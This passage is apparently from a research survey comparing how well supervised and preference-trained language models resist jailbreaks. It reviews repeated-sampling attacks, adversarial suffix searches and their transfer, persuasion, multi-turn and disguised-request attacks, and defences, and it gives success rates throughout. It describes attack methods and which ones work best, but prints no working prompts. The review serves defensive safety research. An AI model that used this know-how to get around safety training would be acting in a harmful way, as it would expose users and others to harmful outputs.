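Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, sent a model up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of each harmful request and scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier. They describe their Llama-2-7B as instruction-tuned and trained to refuse, which fits the chat version. This model gave a harmful answer to 91.4% of requests within 1,200 attempts and to 98% within 3,600.

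They attribute this weakness to the models' reliance on a single internal pattern of activity for refusal. Blocking that pattern disabled most refusals in the chat models they studied, and all six attacks in their main test weakened it. In each round of their remedy, they find a pattern that controls refusal, block it along with all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse anyway. After several rounds, the model has more than one way to recognise and decline a harmful request, so an attack that suppresses one of them no longer succeeds automatically.

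| Training added to the chat model | Llama-2-7B, 7,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 58% | 12% |
| Adversarial training on input representations | 22% | 48% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal, which blocks one refusal pattern | 24% | 8% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 14% | 12% |

The second row shows the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow safety. It helped Llama much less than the other methods, so learning to recover after a bad opening isn't enough against thousands of varied attempts. Coalson and Hong's method had the lowest figure for Llama but not for Gemma. The results at 7,200 attempts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 requests. If so, 14% means 7 failures, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 26%. A test of that size is too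 small to rank the four best methods on Llama, but the drop from 98% is far too large to be chance.

Coalson and Hong's safety loss is the ordinary SFT loss on refusals the model itself had written, computed while the refusal patterns are blocked. Their safety training used no preference training. But they started from a chat model that could already refuse, so the result doesn't show that the same training would protect a base model or one tuned only on LIMA's examples.

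After retraining, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Llama answered fell from 72% to 46%, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more of everything. Gemma's share fell less, from 98% to 88%. Even after retraining with this method, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests when the researchers began the answer with the first words of a harmful reply.

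## Adversarial prompts against supervised and preference-trained models

An attacker can write an adversarial prompt to try to make a rare harmful answer common, instead of repeating a prompt until one appears.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model still gives some probability. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

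P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before the user has typed anything. Each sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part generated it. A sentence that is more probable under the bad part, P₋, than under P₊ shifts weight towards P₋, as in Bayes' rule. If sentences from P₋ are typically e^β times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, then n of them raise the odds of P₋ from about α to about α · e^(βn). Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds by 100. The odds are even after three sentences, and after five P₋ has 99.99% of the weight.

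The number of sentences that is certain to be enough is

n = (1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

A prompt this long brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where γ is a negative upper bound on the bad part's average score and ε can be as small as the attacker likes. The required length depends on α only through a logarithm, so training that makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds just log(1,000)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or 1.5 sentences in the example.

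Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the theorem requires that the two remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and that the worse part keeps behaving badly whatever comes before it. The theorem wouldn't apply to a model that returned to refusing after any amount of bad text, because that model would have no part that keeps behaving badly. The prompt must also fit within the model's input limit. And a low average score for single sentences doesn't mean that the model has given a complete, usable answer to a harmful request.

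Wolf and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. Because nobody can extract the bad part from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the chat model with text the copy generated. The chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what their estimates of α and β implied. A standard safety instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

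### Why the theorem can't rank the two kinds of training

Sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest behaviour score doesn't remove the weakness, because the sufficient prompt length grows by only (log n)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models. With 16 answers and β = 5, about half a sentence more is enough. In a conversation, each well-behaved reply counts as evidence for P₊, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

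This applies to both SFT-only and preference-trained models, because neither kind of training normally reduces a behaviour's probability to exactly zero. The required prompt length depends on β as well as α. Preference training may lower α, which lengthens the prompt, but also raise β, which shortens it. In the Llama 2 experiments, the estimated β was about five times as high for the RLHF-trained chat model as for the base model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

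Suppose an SFT-only model has α = 10⁻⁴ and β = 2, while a preference-trained model has α = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10. Without its two smaller terms, the formula gives a prompt length of 4.6 sentences for the SFT-only model and 2.1 for the preference-trained model, even though the bad part's weight is 100,000 times smaller in the preference-trained model. If β were 2 for both, the preference-trained model would need 10.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues did not estimate these values for an SFT-only model, and their formula gives a length that is sufficient but not necessarily the shortest that works, so only experiments can show which kind of model is harder to break.

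### Thirteen models and 25 requests

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy, provides the most direct comparison, using 13 open chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had gone through RLHF or DPO for safety. The other seven, from the Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala, MPT and OpenChat families, had not.

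Their main attack used full access to a model's weights to search automatically for a 20-token adversarial suffix. The team ran three searches for each model or group of models, all with the same 25 AdvBench requests and each lasting up to 24 hours. As in their test of Lima-7B, they used greedy decoding, 64-token answers and Llama-Guard as the judge.

Some chat models answer many harmful requests without any attack, so the team measured the rise in ASR that the suffix caused:

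ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it).

If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of plain requests and to 70% with the suffix, its ΔASR is 50 points. The measure isolates the effect of the attack, but it can make a very unsafe model look safer than it is, because a model that already gives harmful answers to 80% of plain requests can't have a ΔASR above 20 points. With 25 requests, each harmful answer changes the rate by 4 points.

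### Models that looked safe until the attack

Meade and colleagues added several models to test whether SFT alone can produce robust refusals. Saferpaca-7B was trained on the 2,000 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues. SelfAlign-7B was trained on answers that a base model generated under a short list of human-written guidelines. DistilLlama2-7B was trained to reproduce the answers of Llama2-7B-Chat. On sets of plain harmful requests, all three were almost as safe as the preference-trained models. Vicuna-7B and Koala-7B were clearly less safe but still refused most of the time.

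After 100 search steps, the suffixes had raised the ASR by at least 40 points on Vicuna-7B, Saferpaca-7B, SelfAlign-7B, DistilLlama2-7B and a 1.3-billion-parameter SFT-only model. Among the preference-trained models, the ASR had not risen on Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, but a DPO-trained version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model became vulnerable as quickly as the SFT-only models.

Longer searches on the preference-trained models had uneven results. On Llama2-13B-Chat, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers after 24 hours of searching, and the average rise across all three was 4 percentage points. The third suffix must therefore have added 12 points, or harmful answers to 3 of the 25 requests.

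System prompts differed between models. Llama 2 and Starling had a long one that told them to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna's asked only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. This might explain some of Vicuna's weakness, but it can't easily explain the failures of Saferpaca-7B, SelfAlign-7B and DistilLlama2-7B, because the team trained those three with Llama 2's system prompt.

DistilLlama2-7B is the most revealing case because it had the same base model as Llama2-7B-Chat and was trained on that model's answers. On plain requests, its average rate of harmful answers was even lower than Starling-7B-β's. But its ASR rose by at least 40 points within 100 steps, while Llama2-7B-Chat's didn't rise at all. Training on a robust model's answers had taught DistilLlama2-7B to refuse plain harmful requests, but hadn't made it as robust to adversarial prompts.

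One possible reason is that SFT trained the copy on the answers Llama2-7B-Chat wrote, which don't show how improbable that model made the harmful alternatives. The training prompts also came from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, so the copy probably saw few examples of how the original responds to hostile input.

### New requests and other models

A suffix is more dangerous if it works beyond the requests used to find it. Meade and colleagues tried their suffixes on 25 new AdvBench requests and on four other sets. Against the SFT-only models in their main results, the suffixes still worked, even on hate speech and controversial topics that the search had not covered. The effect was weaker on Q-Harm. It was larger on the new AdvBench requests than on the original 25, but the new ones may just have been easier. Most of the requests were similar in length and style, so the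 suffixes might work less well on longer ones.

A suffix transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Meade and colleagues collected suffixes from 21 sources, each a single model or a small group of models, and looked for the best transfer to each target model. Almost nothing transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, but Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B were often vulnerable.

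Adversarial suffixes still did not transfer reliably between models. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted transferred suffixes even though it had no RLHF or DPO for safety, and suffixes from Llama2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version. Two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred inconsistently and worked especially poorly against preference-trained models.

These results seem to contradict a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, which introduced the suffix search and reported that its suffixes transferred widely. To investigate, Meade and colleagues repeated part of that work with the original settings. They searched for 500 steps, tested on 388 further requests, counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and kept the best of three suffixes. The results for the Vicuna models, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat were similar to those in 2023. Llama2-7B-Chat again showed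 no transfer, but the 2023 paper had not reported transfer results for it. The two teams' findings therefore differ mainly because they tested different models.

Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but found little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5-Turbo with RLHF, so preference training evidently doesn't always stop a transferred suffix.

The same adversarial search can also have very different success rates from one run to the next. The BEAST paper reported a 95% success rate on Vicuna-7B, but Meade and colleagues averaged 33% over three runs, with large differences between them.

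### What the suffix tests can't settle

The models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. The 64-token limit can cause an answer to be misclassified if it opens with a warning and then complies, or starts to comply and then stops. Several of the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people attack a model so that its developers can fix the weaknesses they find, and this may account for some of their robustness.

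Llama2-7B-Chat is not immune to suffixes, even though Meade and colleagues measured an ASR of zero after 100 steps. In their study of shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 65.6% with suffixes on AdvBench for the same model. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare the rates directly, but a persistent attacker can clearly get through. Meade and colleagues found a large difference in how much searching that takes.

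### Earlier attacks by people

People were attacking chat models by hand before automated suffixes existed. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make a model behave badly in conversation. They used models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four forms:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
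- a model whose prompt contained 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- the same prompted model with a filter that sampled 16 answers and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF to earn high scores from the preference model

The 14 examples made no clear difference. The filtered models were the hardest to break, though often because they gave evasive answers. RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other three forms showed no such trend. The largest RLHF model had harmlessness scores as good as those of the filtered model.

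The RLHF result needs caution because a preference model supplied the harmlessness scores, and RLHF had trained the models to earn high scores of this kind. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with model size, but those ratings are noisy. Reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their Fleiss' kappa (read on the same scale as Cohen's) was only 0.49 on this yes-or-no judgement.

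The filter's success is consistent with the theorem, under which choosing among 16 answers makes an attacker's task only slightly harder. The theorem concerns prompts built from the bad part's own text, and crowdworkers don't write like that. The preference model had also learnt from earlier attacks by the same pool of workers, so it was filtering the kind of attack it was best trained to handle.

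Ganguli and colleagues did not test a model tuned with SFT on ordinary example answers, so their study can't compare the two kinds of training. It did show that feedback from attacks could make a model harder for people to break. Llama 2's developers relied on the same idea a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that they wrote only a few thousand supervised safety examples before switching entirely to RLHF, partly because RLHF might make the model more robust to jailbreaks. After safety training with RLHF, fewer answers had very low safety scores, though a reward model again assigned the scores.

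### A few hundred safety examples

Two months after Llama 2, Bianchi and colleagues argued in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a method that needed far fewer resources could do much to make models safer. They read 50 answers that a LLaMA model tuned without safety data gave to malicious instructions, and 44 were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the answers much less harmful without lowering scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000 examples, the model began to refuse too much, responding with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

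In one of their tests, models that had learnt to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions did. If refusals depend this much on ordinary wording, an automated search through many suffixes is likely to find some that get past them even more often.

Saferpaca-7B refused nearly all plain harmful requests, but adversarial suffixes overcame its refusals within 100 steps. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore weak evidence that an SFT-only model will withstand an attack.

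### Emotional pressure and a rival suffix search

SFT-only models might resist attacks in ordinary language better than suffixes of near-random tokens, which are an unusual kind of input. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on the 520 requests in AdvBench. One attack used emotional pressure in plain English. Another added a suffix found by a search that needs only the model's answers, not its weights. The team ran both attacks with and without an extra instruction about how the answer should begin.

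The table shows the ASR for six of the models. The Zephyr and Mistral models all have the same base model, Mistral-7B.

| Model | Training | Pressure with instruction | Pressure alone | Suffix with instruction | Suffix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr SFT | SFT | 85% | 49% | 95% | 54% |
| Zephyr DPO | SFT and DPO | 9% | 23% | 19% | 33% |
| Mistral constitutional | SFT | 17% | 0.9% | 52% | 4% |
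| Mistral Anthropic | DPO | 15% | 0.1% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 4% | 0.3% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SFT and RLHF | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The attacks explain little of the large difference between the Zephyr models. With the extra instruction and no attack, the SFT version already gave harmful answers to 80% of requests, compared with 20% for the DPO version.

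The Mistral pair is more informative because the SFT model's training data included examples of harmless behaviour. With the extra instruction but no attack, the SFT model's ASR was about 23%, against 14% for the DPO model. Emotional pressure barely changed either figure. The suffix roughly doubled the SFT model's rate and halved the DPO model's. The suffix results agree with Meade and colleagues, but the emotional pressure results suggest that an SFT-only model with suitable safety data can withstand some plain-language attacks about as well as a preference-trained one.

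The gap between the Mistral models almost disappears without the extra instruction, so a single test could support either conclusion. The figures also have problems, so only the large differences deserve much confidence. Machado and colleagues report two different rates for Vicuna under the same emotional pressure, 57% and 91%, so the table leaves that model out.

### Conversations and disguised requests

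*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of attacks, testing 13 methods on 10 models with requests from the HarmBench collection. Mistral-7B-Instruct is the closest of these to an SFT-only model, since the only safety measure the paper lists for it is a system prompt. The paper lists SFT and DPO for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and safety reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini |
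|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation over several turns | 76% | 68% | 69.5% | 35.5% | 53% |
| Persuasion | 60% | 39% | 63.5% | 15% | 10% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 79.5% | 37% | 54% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Mutated prompt templates | 85% | 23% | 88.5% | 1% | 9% |
| Other languages | 48% | 47% | 21% | 17% | 2% |
| Request disguised as a harmless task | 91% | 66% | 86.5% | 79.5% | 68.5% |
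| Average of all 13 attacks | 61.9% | 41.6% | 61.6% | 23.2% | 16.8% |

On average, Llama 3 was about 20 points harder to break than Mistral. The gap was large for templates and rewriting, small for conversations, and absent for other languages. The strongest attack against both models, which adapts the prompt to the model, succeeded slightly more often against Llama 3 (97%) than against Mistral (91%). The two models have different developers and base models, so training method is only one possible explanation for these differences.

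DeepSeek-V3's result is a reason not to expect too much from preference training or reinforcement learning. The model is far larger than Mistral 7B and had reinforcement learning for safety, yet its average was practically the same.

The conversation attack worked on every model in the study, with success rates between 25% and 79.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training consists mostly of short exchanges with a single request. In Wolf and colleagues' theoretical model, by contrast, a conversation favours the defender, since each good reply makes further good behaviour more probable. That advantage may be small in practice if the attacker's early questions look harmless, because helpful replies to them provide no evidence that the model should refuse what comes next.

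### How newer models fare

Newer preference-trained models are often much harder to break. In the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 23.6%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, also from 2025, averaged 61.8%. Commercial services may also filter requests and answers, so a low rate doesn't necessarily come from the model's training.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tests 30 attacks on 10 models under the same conditions and with the same judge. The average attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 29.5%. Six attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded 94% of the time. The average against the company's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, was only 9.1%, and half the attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the highest rate is more relevant to security than the average, and by that standard neither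 model was robust.

Known attacks become less effective as developers respond to them. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) introduces an attack that succeeded on 75% of 400 HarmBench requests against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and on 86% against the older Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers disclosed the attack and later tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Against that model, four older attacks had success rates of 3.8%, 2.5%, 0% and 0%. The new attack was far less effective than before but still worked on some requests.

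The 3.8% success rate is for the same rewriting attack that succeeded on 79.5% of requests against Mistral 7B in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. The two tests aren't identical, but the choice of requests or judge alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to preference training, because none of these benchmarks includes a recent SFT-only model of similar size and capability.

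## Whether the training method causes the difference

When Meade and colleagues compared 13 models, a search for adversarial suffixes broke SFT-only models much faster than most preference-trained ones. This doesn't show that preference training caused the difference, because developers don't choose their training methods at random. A company that can afford preference data can usually afford other things that make a model safer.

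### Other differences between the models

Safety data is the most obvious of these. LIMA's training set contained only 13 refusals, while Saferpaca-7B's had far more safety examples. Llama 2's developers wrote a few thousand supervised safety examples and then added RLHF for safety. If Llama 2 refuses more reliably, that may be because it was trained on more examples of what to refuse, and SFT on an equally large set might have worked as well.

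Another possible cause of the difference is red-teaming, which several of the preference-trained models had gone through. Training on the failures that red-teamers find should help a model resist attacks, whether developers use SFT or a preference method. Preference-trained models have also usually had SFT first, so they have had more training in total.

Adversarial suffixes quickly broke Saferpaca-7B, SelfAlign-7B and DistilLlama2-7B but not Llama2-7B-Chat. All four started from the same base model, so the difference must come from something after pretraining. Data, red-teaming, budget and method all differed at that stage.

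### A pair trained on the same data

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* includes one comparison that removes most of these differences. Two copies of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small base model, were trained on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements about which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. One copy was trained with SFT and the other with DPO. The search found successful adversarial suffixes equally fast for both copies, and the average rise in ASR was similar. If preference training in itself made a model robust, suffixes should have been harder to find for the DPO copy.

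Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the result and didn't test it by training a larger pair. Size alone is also a doubtful explanation, because Google's Gemma 2B, a preference-trained model that isn't much larger, resisted suffixes found on other models. Those suffixes are an easier test than ones found by searching on the model itself, so this evidence isn't conclusive. If DPO does need a certain amount of data or scale before it helps, the method isn't sufficient by itself, as the team concedes.

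The pair is also only weak evidence that the method makes no difference. With only 25 requests, a gap of 10 or even 20 points between the two copies could easily be due to chance. At this size and with this data, the result rules out a difference as large as the one between DistilLlama2-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

### Scores after each stage of training

Some developers publish their models' scores after every stage of training. These scores allow a comparison of the same model before and after preference training, with the base model and SFT data held fixed. The table shows scores from *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), where higher is safer. In both families, reinforcement learning follows DPO and produces the final model.

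| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | none |
| Tülu 3 70B, Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 | none |
| Tülu 3 8B, WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | none |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, HarmBench | 66.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, JailbreakTrigger | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.3 | 86.4 |
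| Olmo 3 Think 32B, WildJailbreak (harmful) | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |

Preference training made Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak. The Do-Anything-Now test puts harmful requests from HarmBench into templates from a well-known family of jailbreaks. The 8B model failed on 11.7% of the 300 prompts after SFT and 30.3% after DPO, a rise far too large to be chance. The smaller rise during reinforcement learning is borderline for the 8B model and could well be chance for the 70B model. Scores on WildGuardTest barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have missed the added vulnerability.

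The SFT-only version of Tülu 3 8B also did better than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with the same base whose developers used DPO, and which scored 45.0 on the same jailbreaks. The most likely reason is the training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that Tülu 3's safety data enters during SFT and includes jailbreaks written by real users, some of which also appear in public benchmarks. The SFT-only version's score of 88.3 may therefore partly reflect familiarity with such prompts, and the model might do worse against an unfamiliar attack. But the same reservation applies to any preference-trained model whose developers trained it on red-teaming results.

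Olmo 3 Think 32B moved in the opposite direction. DPO changed its scores by about 3 points or less, and the final model was somewhat safer on all three tests. The large gains appeared only in the later version, Olmo 3.1, and they came with a drop from 99.7 to 92.3 in its score on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

*Olmo 3* also gives scores for finished models from other developers. Qwen 3 32B scored 12.6 on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, lower than Olmo's 17.6 after SFT alone. A high score on the harmful prompts means little without the matching score on the harmless ones. K2-V2 70B scored 99.6 on the harmful prompts and 5.7 on the harmless ones, so it seems to have refused nearly every prompt of this style.

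*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests the smaller Olmo 3 7B on two sets of unsafe requests. The figures here are shares of unsafe answers, so lower is safer.

| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

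SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers in both lines. DPO then raised the share of unsafe answers in both. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model had been after SFT. The two SFT models differed more from each other than either did from the final model in its own line. Both used SFT on the same base model, so that difference must come from the content of the training examples or how the developers trained on them.

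The same study tested five RL-Zero models, which had no SFT or DPO and differed in the tasks their training rewarded. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of requests, the one trained on maths to 35.1%, and the one trained on general tasks to 55.7%, which is worse than the base model. The effect of reinforcement learning on safety therefore seems to depend on which tasks it rewards.

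### Preference data that rewards helpfulness

DPO may have weakened Tülu 3 because most preference data isn't about safety. If the people or models judging the answers mainly reward helpfulness, they may favour an answer that complies over one that refuses. The reward example in the section on training methods shows how such a preference changes the odds of a weak answer.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured this kind of loss in a controlled experiment. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. They then gave all six the same SFT on 100,000 examples, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.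 They also made a seventh copy without the extra 500 million tokens.

The measure was the share of plain harmful requests that a model refused, not a jailbreak success rate. An answer counted as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. Keyword matching is crude, but a trained classifier agreed with it on 97–99% of the answers the team checked. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell during DPO.

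| Last text before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest (unsafe) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web pages | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety material | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The web copy refused about 90% of the requests after SFT but only about 57% after DPO. Reinforcement learning on an unrelated task had a similar effect. Training the web copy to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered its refusal rate by 16.9 points. The exact solution for the preference objective doesn't explain this drop, because it treats each prompt separately and an arithmetic reward doesn't favour any answer to a harmful request. The likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on one task also changes its answers to others.

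How much refusal remained depended on the last material used in pretraining. The safety material consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. It didn't make the model refuse more after SFT, but it reduced the later loss of refusal by about 8 points compared with web text. When two models were trained on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, the one that finished with the safety text lost about 21 points and the other lost about 36. Text about norms and the governance of models gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusals.

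These figures come from a model very early in pretraining, and the team's own checks suggest that they overstate the danger for a finished model. When the team repeated the experiment on a checkpoint of the same model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the benefit of the safety text fell from 9.1 points to 0.5, presumably because 500 million tokens were now such a small part of the training data. The web copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it can't have lost more than about 15 points. The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless prompts, so keeping more refusals isn't purely a gain.

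The experiment makes it harder to generalize from the stage-by-stage scores. Two models can behave almost identically after SFT but respond differently to the same preference training, so a drop or gain in one model family may not recur in another.

### Preference data aimed at safety

Preference training can also make models less vulnerable when the data rewards safety. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used DPO to train three chat models to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one for each of 5,406 harmful requests. Averaged over the three models, the success rate of a role-play jailbreak fell from 41.1% to 2.7%, and the success rate of an attack telling the model not to refuse fell from 28.8% to 1.7%. The models' refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 20.5% to 27.7%.

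DPO had the lowest ASR in the study, but the study didn't include SFT. The three alternatives were forms of steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes without changing its weights. All of them used the same 5,406 examples, and the best one cut the two ASRs only to 30.8% and 19.8%. The researchers would have had to run SFT on only the 5,406 safe answers to learn whether the unsafe answers helped. The three models were also finished chat models, so they could already refuse.

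Guan and colleagues varied the data while keeping the method fixed. On the smallest model, DPO worked better with more preference pairs, and also when every pair contrasted a clearly safe answer with a clearly unsafe one. So even with the same method and base model, robustness depends on how much data developers use and how they select it.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, provide a case where safety-focused preference training wasn't enough. They studied Safe-RLHF, a method that trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harm. It then looks for the model that satisfies

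maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

where d is the highest average harm score allowed. On 120 jailbreak prompts that the team had kept out of training, a Safe-RLHF model gave 98 unsafe answers, or 82%. A variant that the team developed gave 14, or 12%. The variant's own cost model scored these answers, which may exaggerate the gap.

The variant changes the cost model and the constraint. Its cost model learns only from answers that people labelled safe or unsafe, whereas the original also learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. In one test, the original cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, so its judgments weren't very informative. The variant also replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty, λ · max(E[c] − d, 0), which applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained models with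 every combination and had people judge the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 64.0% |
| Original | New | 70.3% |
| New | Original | 75.3% |
| New | New | 93.6% |

All four models were trained with RLHF, yet their share of safe answers ranged from 64.0% to 93.6%. Versions of one method can therefore differ by as much as people attribute to having preference training at all. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the test prompts came from the team's own collection.

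Both objectives also limit harm only on average. A model can stay below the limit on its training prompts while a jailbreak gets a harmful answer almost every time. The paper proves a bound on average harm for the new objective, but that doesn't guarantee a limit for any individual prompt, let alone one that an attacker designs after training.

### Supervised data aimed at jailbreaks

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce robust models when its examples include attacks. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Tulu2-7B on WildJailbreak, a large set of plain and adversarial requests. The models were safer on both kinds of request when the fine-tuning data included every component of WildJailbreak than when it left some out.

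*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) teaches a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained this way with SFT, resisted an average of 90.5% of harmful requests across several jailbreak methods. A DPO-trained model based on Qwen2-7B-Instruct resisted 82.0%, and another model trained with SFT resisted 71.7%. The 8.5-point gap between the first SFT model and the DPO model may not come from the training method, because their base models differ. The two SFT models were 18.8 points apart, which again suggests that the content of the training examples matters a great deal.

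When the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the same behaviour, the figure rose to 99.3%. The judge in that test had also supplied the reward during training, which could have inflated the score, but two other judges gave similar results. Rewarding the model's own answers therefore improved on SFT in this case. The reward was for safety, unlike the arithmetic reward that made Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's models refuse less.

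The oddest case comes from economics. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train OpenAI's GPT-4o on worked solutions to games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, written from the point of view of either a self-interested or a moral player. The "preferences" in the title are a player's goals in a game, not judgements between answers. They then tested the model on 100 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. Its safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreak methods for each prompt, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.84.

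None of the training examples were about refusing harmful requests, so it isn't clear why the training worked. The model fully answered 96% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 92% before fine-tuning, so it hadn't simply begun to refuse everything. Learning to reason through the consequences of a choice may have carried over to deciding whether to help. But GPT-4o had already had preference training, and the economics data may have helped it make better use of something it had learned then. The result shows that SFT can make a preference-trained model more robust, but not that it can make a base model robust.

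### 150 models with the same safety training

Each of these comparisons uses only a few models, often one per method. Chang and colleagues measured how much models can vary when the training method stays the same. They started with 75 base models of one billion parameters each, which another group had pretrained on 25 data sets, or "recipes", with three runs per recipe. Runs within a recipe had the same data and length and differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its data.

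Every base model then went through Tülu 3's SFT and a stage of DPO in two separate runs, each with the examples in a different random order. This produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, and the WildGuard classifier labeled which answers were refusals. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one for each prompt.

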